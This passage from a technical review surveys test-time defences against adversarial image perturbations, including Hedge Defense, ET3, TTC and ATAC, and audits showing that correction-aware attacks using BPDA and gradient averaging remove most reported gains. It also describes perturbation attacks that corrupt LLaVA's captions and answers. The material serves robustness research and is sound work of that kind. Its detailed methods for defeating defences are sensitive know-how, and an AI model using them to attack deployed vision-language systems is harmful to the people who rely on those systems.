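| Most robust network tested | PGD | 69.16% | 69.34% | 71.43% |
| Most robust network tested | AutoAttack | 66.16% | 67.76% | 72.66% |
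| Most robust network tested | All nine | 66.15% | 66.24% | 68.61% |

Under AutoAttack, the correction adds 8.19 points on the TRADES network, compared with 1.42 for noise alone. On the ordinary network it adds 1.25 points and noise alone adds 1.20, so the 20 gradient steps add only 0.05 points more than noise alone.

Hedge Defense's steps are strong enough to change an ordinary network's predictions. When Wu and colleagues ran the method in reverse on clean images, moving them towards an undecided prediction, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.78% to 21.06%, while the TRADES network's fell only from 84.92% to 79.97%. After a PGD attack on the ordinary network, however, following the gradient doesn't lead back to the true class.

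Another variant raised the loss of one randomly chosen class at each step. On robust networks it did about as well as the standard version. On the ordinary network under PGD, its accuracy was roughly 1/K, the same as guessing among K classes (10% for CIFAR-10).

The robust networks all gained. Two of the 25 have identical figures in every column, probably because of a copying error, which leaves 24 distinct sets of results. Their gains under AutoAttack range from 3.4 to 12.0 points and average 7.5. Initial robustness made little difference within this group: the eight least robust networks gained 7.1 points on average, the middle eight 8.1 and the eight most robust 7.3. The correction also helped on harder datasets. The best CIFAR-100 network went from 37.29% to 45.00% under AutoAttack, and an adversarially trained ImageNet network went from 33.18% to 38.54% under PGD at 4/255.

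The AutoAttack gains probably overstate the defence's benefit. AutoAttack is the stronger test without a correction, but after Hedge Defense both robust networks in the table score lower against plain PGD. According to Croce and colleagues, this is partly because AutoAttack returns the clean image whenever it fails. Over all nine attacks together, the 24 gains shrink to between 0.9 and 5.4 points, and even these were measured against attacks that ignored the correction. These results date from 2021, and later tests with attacks that accounted for the correction removed most of the remaining gains.

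### Attacks that stop at the boundary

The ordinary network did recover greatly against some of the nine attacks. RayS is an attack that uses only the label the network returns.

| Attack | Ordinary: no correction | Noise | Hedge Defense | TRADES: no correction | Noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.04% | 84.37% | 84.29% | 53.56% | 69.33% | 74.31% |
| RayS | 0.04% | 79.15% | 79.43% | 59.69% | 71.29% | 73.94% |
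| DeepFool | 0.83% | 74.57% | 74.71% | 58.15% | 65.48% | 71.30% |
| Square | 0.39% | 56.41% | 56.37% | 59.45% | 67.79% | 74.71% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00% | 15.97% | 15.66% | 54.47% | 58.65% | 69.98% |

Random noise does as well as the computed correction in every row for the ordinary network, so the direction of the correction plays no part in the gains. The 84% accuracy under attack is higher than that of any robust network in the study, but it doesn't show that the corrected ordinary network is more robust than they are.

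This happens because all of these attacks except Carlini-Wagner tend to stop just past the decision boundary. FAB, introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), moves along the boundary towards the point closest to the original image (*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, 2021). This makes attacks that minimise the perturbation useful for measuring robustness. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses them to estimate how far each image is from its nearest misclassification, and so how robustness changes with the size of the perturbation.

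An image that has only just crossed the decision boundary is easy to return to its true class. Adding noise restored 84% of the images attacked with FAB, and the network classifies only 91% of clean images correctly under the same noise. If the boundary were flat around the attacked images, symmetric noise would restore about half of them. The higher rate suggests that the wrong class occupies only a narrow region around these images, with the true class on most sides.

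Square and RayS tend to stop at their first success because continuing would be slow. They need roughly 1,000 to 40,000 queries per image, and attacking the 10,000 test images took 20 to 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for PGD.

The ordinary network is still not robust. For every test image, PGD found a perturbation within the same 8/255 that survived both the noise and Hedge Defense. An attacker doesn't need to know about the correction to find one, but does need to keep going after the label changes. Wu and colleagues suggest that Square could continue querying and that FAB could keep some distance from the boundary. The high scores therefore measure how little margin these attacks leave, and a defender who expected only such attacks could add noise and skip the gradient steps.

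AutoAttack contains both FAB and Square, yet the ordinary network scores only 1.25% against it. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each only on the images the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Its first attack, a version of PGD, fools the ordinary network on every image, so FAB and Square are never run.

On the TRADES network, too, noise accounts for much of the gain against the attacks that stop early. It supplies 15.8 of the 20.8 points that Hedge Defense gains against FAB, but only 0.2 of the 3.2 points it gains against PGD. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the noise adds 4.2 points and the correction 15.5, although this attack doesn't aim for a minimal perturbation. The attack raises the highest wrong logit and lowers the true class's logit, and Wu and colleagues think a correction that attacks the false class can weaken that effect. On this network,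 Carlini-Wagner was slightly stronger than PGD before the correction and 11 points weaker afterwards.

### How much robustness the network needs

Against strong attacks, the correction adds several points to the accuracy of adversarially trained networks but almost nothing to that of ordinary ones. It is harder to tell from the CIFAR-10 results how much networks of intermediate robustness gain, because even the weakest robust network scored 42% under AutoAttack. The ET3 experiments of Mirza and colleagues cover more of this range because they include CLIP encoders adversarially trained at perturbation sizes of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255.

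The table gives averages over 14 datasets. The attacks are at 4/255 and do not account for the correction, and the energy uses the benchmark's own classes. ViT-B/32 is a smaller encoder than ViT-L/14. The last column divides the gain by the accuracy lost to the attack without the correction (clean minus robust accuracy).

| Encoder | Trained at | No correction | ET3 | Gain in points | Share of lost accuracy regained |
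|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 1/255 | 8.25% | 11.13% | 2.88 | 6% |
| ViT-B/32, FARE | 1/255 | 5.20% | 8.25% | 3.05 | 6% |
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA | 2/255 | 27.66% | 38.64% | 10.98 | 33% |
| ViT-L/14, FARE | 2/255 | 20.39% | 31.75% | 11.36 | 24% |
| ViT-B/32, TeCoA | 4/255 | 23.76% | 31.87% | 8.11 | 38% |
| ViT-B/32, FARE | 4/255 | 21.24% | 28.50% | 7.26 | 26% |
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA | 4/255 | 32.85% | 40.93% | 8.08 | 35% |
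| ViT-L/14, FARE | 4/255 | 32.77% | 40.60% | 7.83 | 27% |

The gains are small for the encoders trained at 1/255, largest for those trained at 2/255, and somewhat smaller for those trained at 4/255. The last column suggests that the gains are small at 1/255 because ET3 regains only a tiny share of the lost accuracy. That share doesn't fall between 2/255 and 4/255, but the attack removes less accuracy at 4/255, so there is less to regain. For the larger TeCoA encoder, the attack removes 33.8 points of accuracy after training at 2/255, but only 22.8 after training at 4/255.

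On CIFAR-10, Hedge Defense regained 1% of the accuracy that the ordinary network lost under AutoAttack, and 26% for both the TRADES network and the most robust one. The most robust network gained fewer percentage points than the TRADES network because it had lost fewer.

The peak in gains at the middle training strength could come partly from the difference in encoder size, because no encoder was trained at all three strengths. The 1/255 results come only from the smaller encoder and the 2/255 results only from the larger. Gains rise with training strength on the smaller encoder but fall on the larger one.

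PCAM, a tissue dataset on which these encoders do no better than guessing, exaggerates the difference between ET3's gains after training at 2/255 and at 4/255. On PCAM, ET3 raises the larger TeCoA encoder's score by 29.7 points after training at 2/255 and by 5.8 after training at 4/255. Without PCAM, the average gains are 9.5 and 8.3 points for that encoder, and 10.9 and 8.4 for FARE.

Varying the attack on a single encoder avoids the problem of size. With the larger TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 and the long label list, ET3's gain rises from 7.7 points at an attack budget of 2/255 to 12.7 at 6/255, then drops to 7.0 at 10/255. Stronger attacks leave more errors to correct, but the share of lost accuracy that ET3 regains falls throughout, from 47% to 12%.

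The robustness a network needs depends on how strong the attack is. An encoder trained at 1/255 has little protection against an attack four times as strong, but ET3 might help it more against a weaker one. Mirza and colleagues don't report that test.

Robust ImageNet classifiers also tended to gain less when they started out more robust. A ResNet-50 with 35.4% robust accuracy at 4/255 gained 10.8 points from ET3, while four larger networks that started between 55.0% and 58.1% gained 5.8 to 6.8. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Croce and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-tested Hedge Defense on three robust CIFAR-10 networks, using stronger attacks that still did not account for the correction. The least robust network, which started at 45.0%, gained 9.1 points, and the most robust, which started at 63.0%, gained 2.9.

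Contrary to these results, Mirza and colleagues found a larger gain with an ordinary network than with adversarially trained ones. When LLaVA uses an ordinary CLIP encoder, attacks at 4/255 reduce its average score on captions and questions to 1.0, and ET3 raises it to 38.8, a gain of 37.8 points. With the four adversarially trained encoders, the gains ranged from 11.0 to 16.1 points. The attacks were designed to corrupt LLaVA's text, whereas ET3 uses CLIP's similarity scores between the image and a list of labels, so the attacks may not have produced the confident wrong class that defeats the correction on an ordinary classifier. Most of the gain disappears when the attacker takes ET3 into account.

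## What is left when the attacker knows about the correction

Nearly all the gains so far were measured against attacks on the base classifier alone. An attacker who knows about the correction looks instead for a picture that the network still misclassifies after the correction. If this search fails, the system may be robust, or the attack may be too weak. In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-tested nine test-time defences with stronger attacks and found that the robust accuracy originally reported was too high for all nine, in two cases by more than 45 percentage points.

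### Gradients through a correction

Write T for the correction and f for the base classifier, so that the complete system computes f(T(x)). PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to x, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

∇ₓ L(f(T(x)), y) = J_T(x)ᵀ ∇_z L(f(z), y), at z = T(x).

The last factor is the network's ordinary gradient at the corrected picture. J_T is the Jacobian of the correction, a matrix that describes how small changes in the incoming picture change the corrected one.

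For a correction with many steps, the Jacobian is a product of many matrices, one per step. The product can shrink towards zero or become enormous, and computing it means keeping every pass through the network in memory. Differentiating through Hedge Defense has a further problem, because the method uses only the signs of its gradients. Very small changes in the picture usually leave these signs unchanged, so the Jacobian is the identity matrix almost everywhere, apart from the effect of clipping pixel values to the valid range. The pattern that the correction adds stays fixed until a sign flips and then jumps, and the Jacobian doesn't capture these jumps.

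The usual remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real correction to get the output, but computes the gradient as if a simpler function had taken its place. Most often, that function returns its input unchanged:

1. Run the full correction on the current picture x to get T(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at T(x), using only the base classifier.
3. Apply this gradient to x.
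4. Project x back into the attack budget, and repeat.

BPDA works best if the correction is short and simple. For ET3, it is possible to see what the approximation leaves out. If the logits are linear near the picture, one ET3 step before projection has the Jacobian

J_T = I + α Σₖ pₖ (gₖ − ḡ)(gₖ − ḡ)ᵀ,

where gₖ is the gradient of class k's logit and ḡ is the probability-weighted average of these gradients. BPDA keeps the identity matrix I and drops the sum. With two classes, the sum only makes the attacker's gradient longer, so BPDA gives exactly the right direction. With more classes, the direction is only approximate.

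### Averaging over randomness

Some corrections are random. Hedge Defense starts from a random point, and the contrastive correction of Mao and colleagues uses random crops. The same picture then gets a different correction each time, so a gradient from one run may not be accurate for the next. An attacker can average the gradients from several runs on the same picture, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). This doesn't require knowing which random numbers the defender will draw.

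Averaging means the attack needs much more computation. For Hedge Defense, Croce and colleagues averaged four runs at every attack step. To save time, they shortened the correction from 20 steps to 5 while building the attack, then tested the results on the full version. Their attack took 250 steps and about 6,000 gradient computations per picture, compared with 250 gradient computations for the same attack on the base classifier alone.

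### Attacks that return a clean picture

A much simpler mistake can also inflate the results. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture if it fails to change the label, or if the network had already misclassified the picture. This makes no difference when the same network classifies the result, but if the picture then goes through a correction, the correction is tested on an unaltered picture.

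The TRADES network in the Hedge Defense experiments scores 84.92% on clean images and 53.09% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack altered only the 32% of images that account for this difference, so the other 68% reached the correction as clean images. For many of these, the attack had probably found a perturbation that raised the loss without changing the predicted label. A correction might cause the network to misclassify some of those perturbed images, but the test never includes them.

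Croce and colleagues measured the effect on SODEF, a defence by Kang and colleagues that adds a layer to a trained network to steady its features. The base classifier, a TRADES network, scored 53.9% on 1,000 images. Adding SODEF appeared to raise the score by 7 points, to 60.9%, on the images that AutoAttack returned for the base classifier. When they instead transferred the highest-loss images, whether or not these had fooled the base classifier, SODEF scored 52.2%, 1.7 points below the base classifier alone. Hedge Defense likewise scored 69.2% on one network when the attack returned clean images after failing, and 65.9% when it returned the highest-loss ones.

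Transferred attacks are still needed alongside a direct attack on the complete system, because the direct attack's gradients may still be poor. The safest test runs both attacks on every picture and counts the picture as correct only if the system classifies it correctly under both. The two attacks can find quite different pictures. For one CLIP defence, *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports that pictures from the direct attack were much less effective against the undefended model. Some recent work still omits the direct attack. *Beyond False Stability* (2026), for example, computes all its attacks on CLIP alone, on the grounds that real attackers may have the public model without knowing about the defence.

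### Defences on networks with little robustness

Seven of the nine defences in the audit change the input, and two adapt the network or its activations. The main comparison used CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255 for eight of the nine defences. Four of the base classifiers had almost no robustness of their own.

SOAP's paper reported 51.02% robust accuracy for label consistency on the smaller CIFAR-10 network. The attack was FGSM, which takes a single signed gradient step, computed here on the base classifier. In SOAP's experiments FGSM was often a stronger attack than PGD, which is a warning sign, because a longer search should find at least as many errors. Croce and colleagues attacked the complete system with a version of BPDA that averages the gradients at all the pictures along the correction's path, instead of taking the gradient only at the final picture. This pushes the whole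 path towards the wrong class. After 1,000 steps, robust accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 0% for the base classifier.

Chen and colleagues proposed adding small corrections to the activations inside a network. They argued that a correction-aware attack was infeasible, partly because the gradients were too hard to compute. In the audit's reproduction, their defence scored 34.5% against an unaware attack at 2/255. Adding BPDA to the same 20-step attack reduced this to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

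Qian and colleagues had reported 65.07% accuracy under attack for a network with a one-step input correction. The audit differentiated this single step exactly and measured 12.6%. The base classifier alone scored 7.7%, although it had seemed robust against weaker attacks. Attacks computed on this network fooled the system less often than attacks computed on a different one, which suggests that the network's own gradients were misleading.

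The fourth defence, a purifier by Yoon and colleagues that uses a separate generative model, fell from 69.71% to 33.7% robust accuracy. The other three were at most 6 points above their base classifiers.

### Defences on robust networks

The remaining five defences used adversarially trained networks. AID-Purifier, by Hwang and colleagues, trains a small network to recognise attacked pictures and then changes the input until that network classifies it as clean. The running times are multiples of the base classifier's running time alone.

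| Defence | Reported | Found by the audit | Base classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Contrastive correction (Mao and colleagues) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |

None of these defences improved on its base classifier, and four were slightly or clearly worse. A correction can make a system less robust because it gives the attacker another way to cause an error. The attacker can look for pictures that the network classifies correctly until the correction changes them.

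The audit tested Hedge Defense on three robust networks. Against attackers unaware of the correction, the defense gained 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points. In the worst case over transferred and direct attacks, it lost 2.0 points on the first network, made no difference on the second, and gained 0.2 points on the third.

Mao and colleagues' own results suggested that AutoAttack had overestimated their system's robustness. The system scored 67.79% against AutoAttack but 63.83% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is normally the weaker test. AutoAttack had returned mostly clean images. When Croce and colleagues attacked the system using BPDA and averaged 16 runs at each step, it scored 58.4%.

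The contrastive correction compares views of the incoming picture with views of other pictures. The released code took those other pictures from the same batch, so the attacker could alter them too. The audit also used batches of 50 pictures instead of 512 to fit the test on one graphics processor, which may have weakened the defence. Croce and colleagues also rebuilt the correction with comparison pictures that the attacker couldn't alter. That version didn't improve on the base classifier, even against transferred attacks.

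The anti-adversary layer keeps the base classifier's labels, so it can't add real robustness. The audit confirmed this with RayS, the attack that uses only the returned label: accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. This figure still overestimates robustness, since transferring PGD examples from the base classifier reduced both systems to 63.7%, and Alfarra and colleagues had themselves measured 60.53% for the base classifier under AutoAttack.

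AID-Purifier did seem to help on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. At an attack budget of 12/255, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, though a longer attack reduced this to 25.0%. But the base classifier was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues achieved more than 40% robust accuracy on the same task with standard adversarial training alone.

### The case for Hedge Defense

Wu and colleagues anticipated the objection in 2021, before the audit, and reported that Hedge Defense withstood their own correction-aware attacks. Their first attack added one defensive step after every attack step, which weakened it so much that robust accuracy rose above 80%. Their second, essentially BPDA, ran the full correction, took the gradient at the corrected picture and applied it to the attacked one.

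They tried this on a network trained by Carmon and colleagues, which is also one of the audit's three:

| Attack | Base classifier alone | With Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the base classifier | 63.17% | 66.38% |
| PGD on the complete system | 67.08% | 65.78% |

By their count, a gain of 2.61 points remained (65.78 minus 63.17). The audit found none, with 59.2% both with and without the correction.

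Both tests used the same approximate gradient, so the difference must come from the rest of the attack. The audit's attack aimed at five wrong classes in turn, whereas Wu and colleagues used plain PGD. PGD was too weak even without a correction, leaving the base classifier with 63.17% accuracy, compared with 60.13% under AutoAttack. They also took one random start at each attack step instead of averaging several, and they didn't combine the aware and unaware attacks. Combining them matters because, in their table, the aware attack was better against Hedge Defense but worse against the base classifier.

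Wu and colleagues also looked for known signs of misleading gradients and found none. One such sign is a single-step attack beating a many-step attack, but with Hedge Defense in place, robust accuracy was higher against single-step FGSM (68.21%) than against many-step PGD (58.99%). However, both attacks ran on the base classifier alone, so the comparison can't reveal a problem with gradients through the correction. Wu and colleagues also found that averaging made no difference on a system that only adds random noise, but that test doesn't show whether averaging over Hedge Defense's full correction would.

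In later work on CLIP, *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas, 2026) found that both of these simple corrections, Hedge Defense and the anti-adversary layer, provide little robustness at 4/255.

### ET3 on a robust ImageNet classifier

Mirza and colleagues tested ET3 with the audit's protocol. The base classifier was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and the attack budget was 4/255. They attacked ET3 directly using BPDA, with five restarts of 100 steps each. They also ran the same attack on the base classifier alone and tested ET3 on the resulting pictures. They counted a picture as correct only if ET3 classified it correctly under both attacks. ET3 has no random element, so they did not need to average over repeated runs of the defence.

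The base classifier alone scores 34.96%. With ET3, it scores 46.2% against an attacker who doesn't know about the correction and 37.70% in the worst case. The test with the unaware attacker used a slightly different baseline of 35.4%, so ET3 adds 10.8 points in that test and 2.74 points in the worst case, about a quarter as much.

The remaining gain of 2.74 points is progress compared with the audit, where no correction gained anything meaningful on a robust network, but it is small enough for the choice of images to matter. Mirza and colleagues computed robust accuracy on 1,000 images, but the base classifier's 34.96% isn't a whole number of images out of 1,000, so it probably comes from a larger set. On the 1,000 images used for the unaware test, the base classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack is 35.2%. If the worst-case test used the same images, the gain is 2.5 points. If it used different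 ones, random variation between the two sets could explain a good part of the gain.

ET3 lowers this network's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 63.12%. It therefore improves overall accuracy only once about 8% of images are attacked, if the attackers don't know about the correction, or about 25% if they do.

A stronger attack could lower the 37.70% further, because BPDA ignores how ET3's correction step changes with the picture. Mirza and colleagues avoided exact gradients because differentiating through the whole loop made the gradients erratic and caused memory problems. They ran the aware test only on ResNet-50 because it took so much computation, so it's unclear how much of the 5.8 to 6.8 points that larger ImageNet networks gained against unaware attackers they would keep against aware ones. As of December 2026, no independent team seems to have published a correction-aware test of ET3.

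### ET3 on LLaVA

The results for LLaVA depend strongly on its image encoder. The scores below are averages over two captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets, with attacks at 4/255. The last column is the gain against an aware attacker divided by the gain against an unaware one.

| CLIP encoder | No correction | ET3, unaware attacker | ET3, aware attacker | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
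| Ordinary | 0.9 | 16.7 | 4.5 | 23% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 18.3 | 30.9 | 25.5 | 57% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 17.6 | 28.9 | 25.0 | 65% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 19.7 | 30.9 | 28.6 | 79% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 24.1 | 32.8 | 31.0 | 79% |

The ordinary encoder gains the most from ET3 when the attacker is unaware of it and the least when the attacker knows about it. Encoders with stronger adversarial training keep a larger share of their gain against an aware attacker. This may be because an attack on an ordinary encoder, unlike one on a robust encoder, needs only part of its perturbation budget. An attacker who knows about ET3 could then use the rest to find an image that is still misclassified after correction.

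Mirza and colleagues also repeated the test with ET3 limited to the attacker's budget of 4/255 per pixel value. Against attackers who knew about the correction, the ordinary encoder scored 3.3 and the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 31.1, so the pattern doesn't depend on the correction's larger ℓ2 radius.

These averages are rough because they cover 200 samples, apparently 50 from each dataset, so a single answer can change a question-answering score by 2 points. They also mix percentages for question answering with CIDEr scores for captioning. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, and it can exceed 100. LLaVA with the ordinary encoder scores 115.5 on one captioning dataset without an attack.

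The LLaVA test also reports the aware and unaware attacks separately, without taking the worst case for each picture. For the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the aware attack left a score of 39.9 on the Flickr30k captions, slightly higher than the 39.5 left by the unaware attack. An attacker who tried both would do at least as well as with either one, so the robust encoders' remaining gains of 6.9 to 8.9 points are probably too high. ResNet-50 kept only a quarter of its gain, but under the stricter worst-case count, so part of the contrast with the robust encoders may come from the difference in counting.

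### Why the gain from 1.0 to 38.8 is not comparable

In their main LLaVA experiment, Mirza and colleagues reported that ET3 raised the ordinary encoder's score from 1.0 to 38.8. That experiment used 500 pictures from each dataset. The aware attacker, which brought the score down to 4.5, was tested on a smaller sample, where the unaware attack alone already brought it down to 16.7. Comparing 4.5 with 38.8 would therefore exaggerate how much the attacker's knowledge of the correction weakens the defence.

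The attack in the main experiment also stops as soon as the caption score is low enough or the answer is completely wrong. Until then, it runs PGD repeatedly against the uncorrected model, each time with a different reference answer, and keeps the perturbation that lowers the score most. LLaVA with an ordinary encoder fails quickly, so many of its pictures get only part of the planned attack. With a robust encoder, it takes longer to fail, so its pictures get more of the attack. Like FAB and Square on ordinary classifiers, the attack does nothing to ensure that the model's output stays wrong if the picture is changed again.

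Early stopping may not explain the whole difference between 38.8 and 16.7, because Mirza and colleagues say the smaller test used the same settings. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the score on one captioning dataset fell from 61.1 to 19.2. The four robust encoders' scores differ by only 4 to 5 points between the two experiments. For the ordinary encoder, the fair comparison is within the smaller test, where its gain falls from 15.8 points to 3.6 when the attacker knows about the correction.

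### Keeping only the robust features

A different kind of test-time defence leaves the input alone and discards part of what the network computes from it. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, work with the features just before the logits. They find the main directions in which these features vary over the training images, and give each direction i a score for each class c:

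s_c(uᵢ) = λᵢ (β_cᵀ uᵢ)²,

where uᵢ is the direction, λᵢ the variance of the features along it, and β_c the last-layer weights for class c. A direction scores highly if the features vary a lot along it and the class relies on it. The defender keeps the highest-scoring directions for each class and removes the rest from the last layer's weights. This happens once, before any test picture arrives, so it adds no running time.

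The gains are small, and they shrink here too when the attacker knows about the defence. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, accuracy rose from 42.20% to 46.02% when the attacker didn't know about the defence, but only to 43.29% when they did. On an ordinary network, accuracy against informed attackers rose from 1.02% to 4.35%, while clean accuracy fell from 95.28% to 88.53%. In Mirza and colleagues' worst-case results for the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, this method scored 0.28 points below the base classifier. Another test-time method, by Kulkarni and colleagues, gained 0.52 points.

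Singh and colleagues tested a network trained with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which scored 40.12% when they attacked it directly. Adversarial images computed against the version with fewer features reduced the original network's accuracy to 3.92%. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 3.92%, and the 2.21 points that the defence appeared to add to 40.12% are unreliable. Measuring a gain reliably requires strong attacks on both the base classifier and the defence, and a transferred attack can reveal that either test was too weak.

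Singh and colleagues also re-tested two of the audit's defences under AutoAttack, using the network from Carmon and colleagues. The base classifier scored 59.53%, the anti-adversary layer 58.70% and SODEF 57.23%. Singh and colleagues' own method scored 60.72%.

### What the extra computation buys

Hedge Defense takes 21 forward and 20 backward passes for each picture, and the audit found no worthwhile gain from them. SOAP is slower still, at 518 times the base classifier's running time, because it repeats its five steps for 11 correction budgets. ET3 takes only three forward and two backward passes, so it needs far less computation than either, and it gives a larger gain.

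Even so, a defender of an image classifier can often gain more by using the extra computation to run a stronger network. The robust ResNet-50 reaches 37.70% with ET3. A robust ConvNeXt-B, a larger and newer network that Mirza and colleagues also used, scores 55.0% under AutoAttack without correction, and its clean accuracy is 12 points higher. It needs roughly four times the computation of a ResNet-50, which is no more than ET3 adds. The correction makes more sense when the defender can't replace the network or already uses the best one available.

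The trade-off between robustness and running time is better for LLaVA, where two steps of ET3 add only 7.7% to the running time. With a robust encoder, those steps improve results by 6.9 to 8.9 points in the small test against an attacker who knows about the correction.

Croce and colleagues suggest that slow defences might become useful if they require more computation from the attacker than from the defender. The attacker has to run the correction at least once per attack step, and several times if the correction is random. But the defender has to run it on every picture, attacked or not, while the attacker spends computation only on the pictures that matter.

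## Corrections for CLIP models without adversarial training

The corrections described so far gained little on ordinary networks against strong attacks. ET3 did help LLaVA with an ordinary CLIP encoder, but most of that gain disappeared once the attacker knew about the correction. Since 2025, several groups have reported large gains on ordinary CLIP encoders, in some cases from almost zero to more than 80% robust accuracy. Their defences rely mainly on the embedding, the vector that CLIP's encoder produces for an image. They compare the embedding of the incoming image with those of slightly altered copies and look for traces of an attack.

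The energy is a poor signal on these encoders. Wang and colleagues found that ET3 raised an ordinary CLIP encoder's average robust accuracy over 16 image classification datasets from 1.0% to 19.6% against 10-step PGD at 1/255. Against AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD at 4/255, the encoder with ET3 averaged at most 0.3% on each of their four groups of datasets.

### Pushing the embedding away from where it arrived

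Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC) in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*. They added random noise to clean and attacked images and measured how far the embeddings moved. Under weak noise, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean ones, and only stronger noise moved them a long way. Xing and colleagues call this "false stability". It fits Wu and colleagues' earlier finding that random noise restored none of the PGD examples on an ordinary network.

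The proposed explanation is that PGD follows the few directions to which the encoder responds most strongly, and random noise has almost no component along them. But this is also true of noise added to a clean image, so it doesn't fully explain the difference. The measurements, made on 100 images from each of 16 datasets, are better evidence.

TTC tries to move the embedding as far as possible from where it arrived:

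δ = the ζ that maximises ‖f(x′ + ζ) − f(x′)‖₂, subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 4/255,

where f is the image encoder. It works as follows.

1. Add random noise n of up to 4/255 to every pixel value.
2. Compute τ = ‖f(x′ + n) − f(x′)‖ / ‖f(x′)‖, the relative distance that the noise moved the embedding.
3. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean, stop, and classify the noisy image.
4. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that increase the distance, or five if the expected attack budget is 4/255.
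5. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the image with this average added.

The noise also gives the optimisation a starting point. Without it, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient provides no direction.

On the 16 datasets, TTC raised average robust accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17% against 10-step PGD at 1/255, while clean accuracy fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. Under the same attack, Hedge Defense reached 13.81% and random noise alone reached 3.86%. At 4/255, TTC raised robust accuracy from 0.09% to 20.63%, and its extra steps lowered clean accuracy to 55.99%. None of these attacks accounted for the correction.

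TTC's rule for when to counterattack works better on some datasets than on others. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy is 81.18% both with TTC and with random noise alone, so the rule seems to stop the counterattack on nearly every clean image. On ImageNet, clean accuracy is 59.34% with noise alone but 49.39% with TTC.

Unlike Hedge Defense, TTC helps ordinary encoders more than most adversarially trained ones. It added 2.5 points for a TeCoA encoder, 13.9 for a FARE encoder and 36.5 for ordinary CLIP. Xing and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the embedding less sensitive to small pixel changes, so the counterattack can't move it as far.

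TTC's objective rewards distance in any direction, so it doesn't favour the true class. Contrastive Spectral Rectification, which Nie and colleagues posted in January 2026 and published at the machine learning conference ICML, adds a target. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method changes the input so that its embedding moves away from its starting position and towards the embedding of a low-frequency version of the image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, while much of an attack's fine pattern is in the high frequencies. Wang and colleagues found that low-pass filtering alone, without any optimisation, raised robust accuracy from 1.0% to 34.5% at 1/255. The blurred image is therefore a reasonable guide to the right class, at least if the attacker hasn't prepared for the filter.

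### Estimating the way back from altered copies

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, correct the embedding directly and leave the pixels alone. They make five copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. For each copy xᵢ, they compute the shift in the embedding:

vᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f(x′), with average v̄.

On a clean image, these shifts point in scattered directions. On an attacked one, they mostly agree, because flipping and rotating disrupt the adversarial pattern and let the embedding drift back. ATAC measures the agreement as the average cosine similarity between each vᵢ and v̄. If it is above 0.85, the corrected embedding is

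f* = f(x′) + 7v̄,

and otherwise the embedding stays as it was. (The paper prints the subtraction in vᵢ the other way round. This is probably a slip, since it would move the embedding away from the altered copies.)

*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* proposes Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD), which uses the same idea with 31 copies, made by cropping, compressing, blurring and adding noise. DBD keeps the 16 copies that CLIP classifies with the lowest entropy and moves the embedding by 2.5 times their average shift. The estimated direction was accurate on five datasets, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the direction back to the clean image's embedding.

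Against 10-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC raised average robust accuracy over 13 datasets from 0.11% to 80.94%, while its clean accuracy was 60.20%. On Country211, where the task is to guess which country a photograph comes from, ordinary CLIP correctly classifies 15.25% of clean images, and ATAC 65.55% of attacked ones. DBD averaged 91.3% on attacked images and 64.1% on clean ones over ten datasets.

### How robust accuracy came to exceed clean accuracy

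An attack shouldn't make a classifier more accurate. Su and Balogh suspected that the attack itself revealed the correct label. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect, which they call label leakage, in detail in *ReACT-CLIP*.

Standard PGD raises the loss of the true class, even for an image that CLIP already misclassifies. The perturbation then pushes the embedding further from the true class, in a direction that depends on the true label. A correction that estimates and reverses this direction moves the embedding towards the true class. If the correction moves the embedding further than the attack did, CLIP can assign the image to a different class from the one it gave the clean image.

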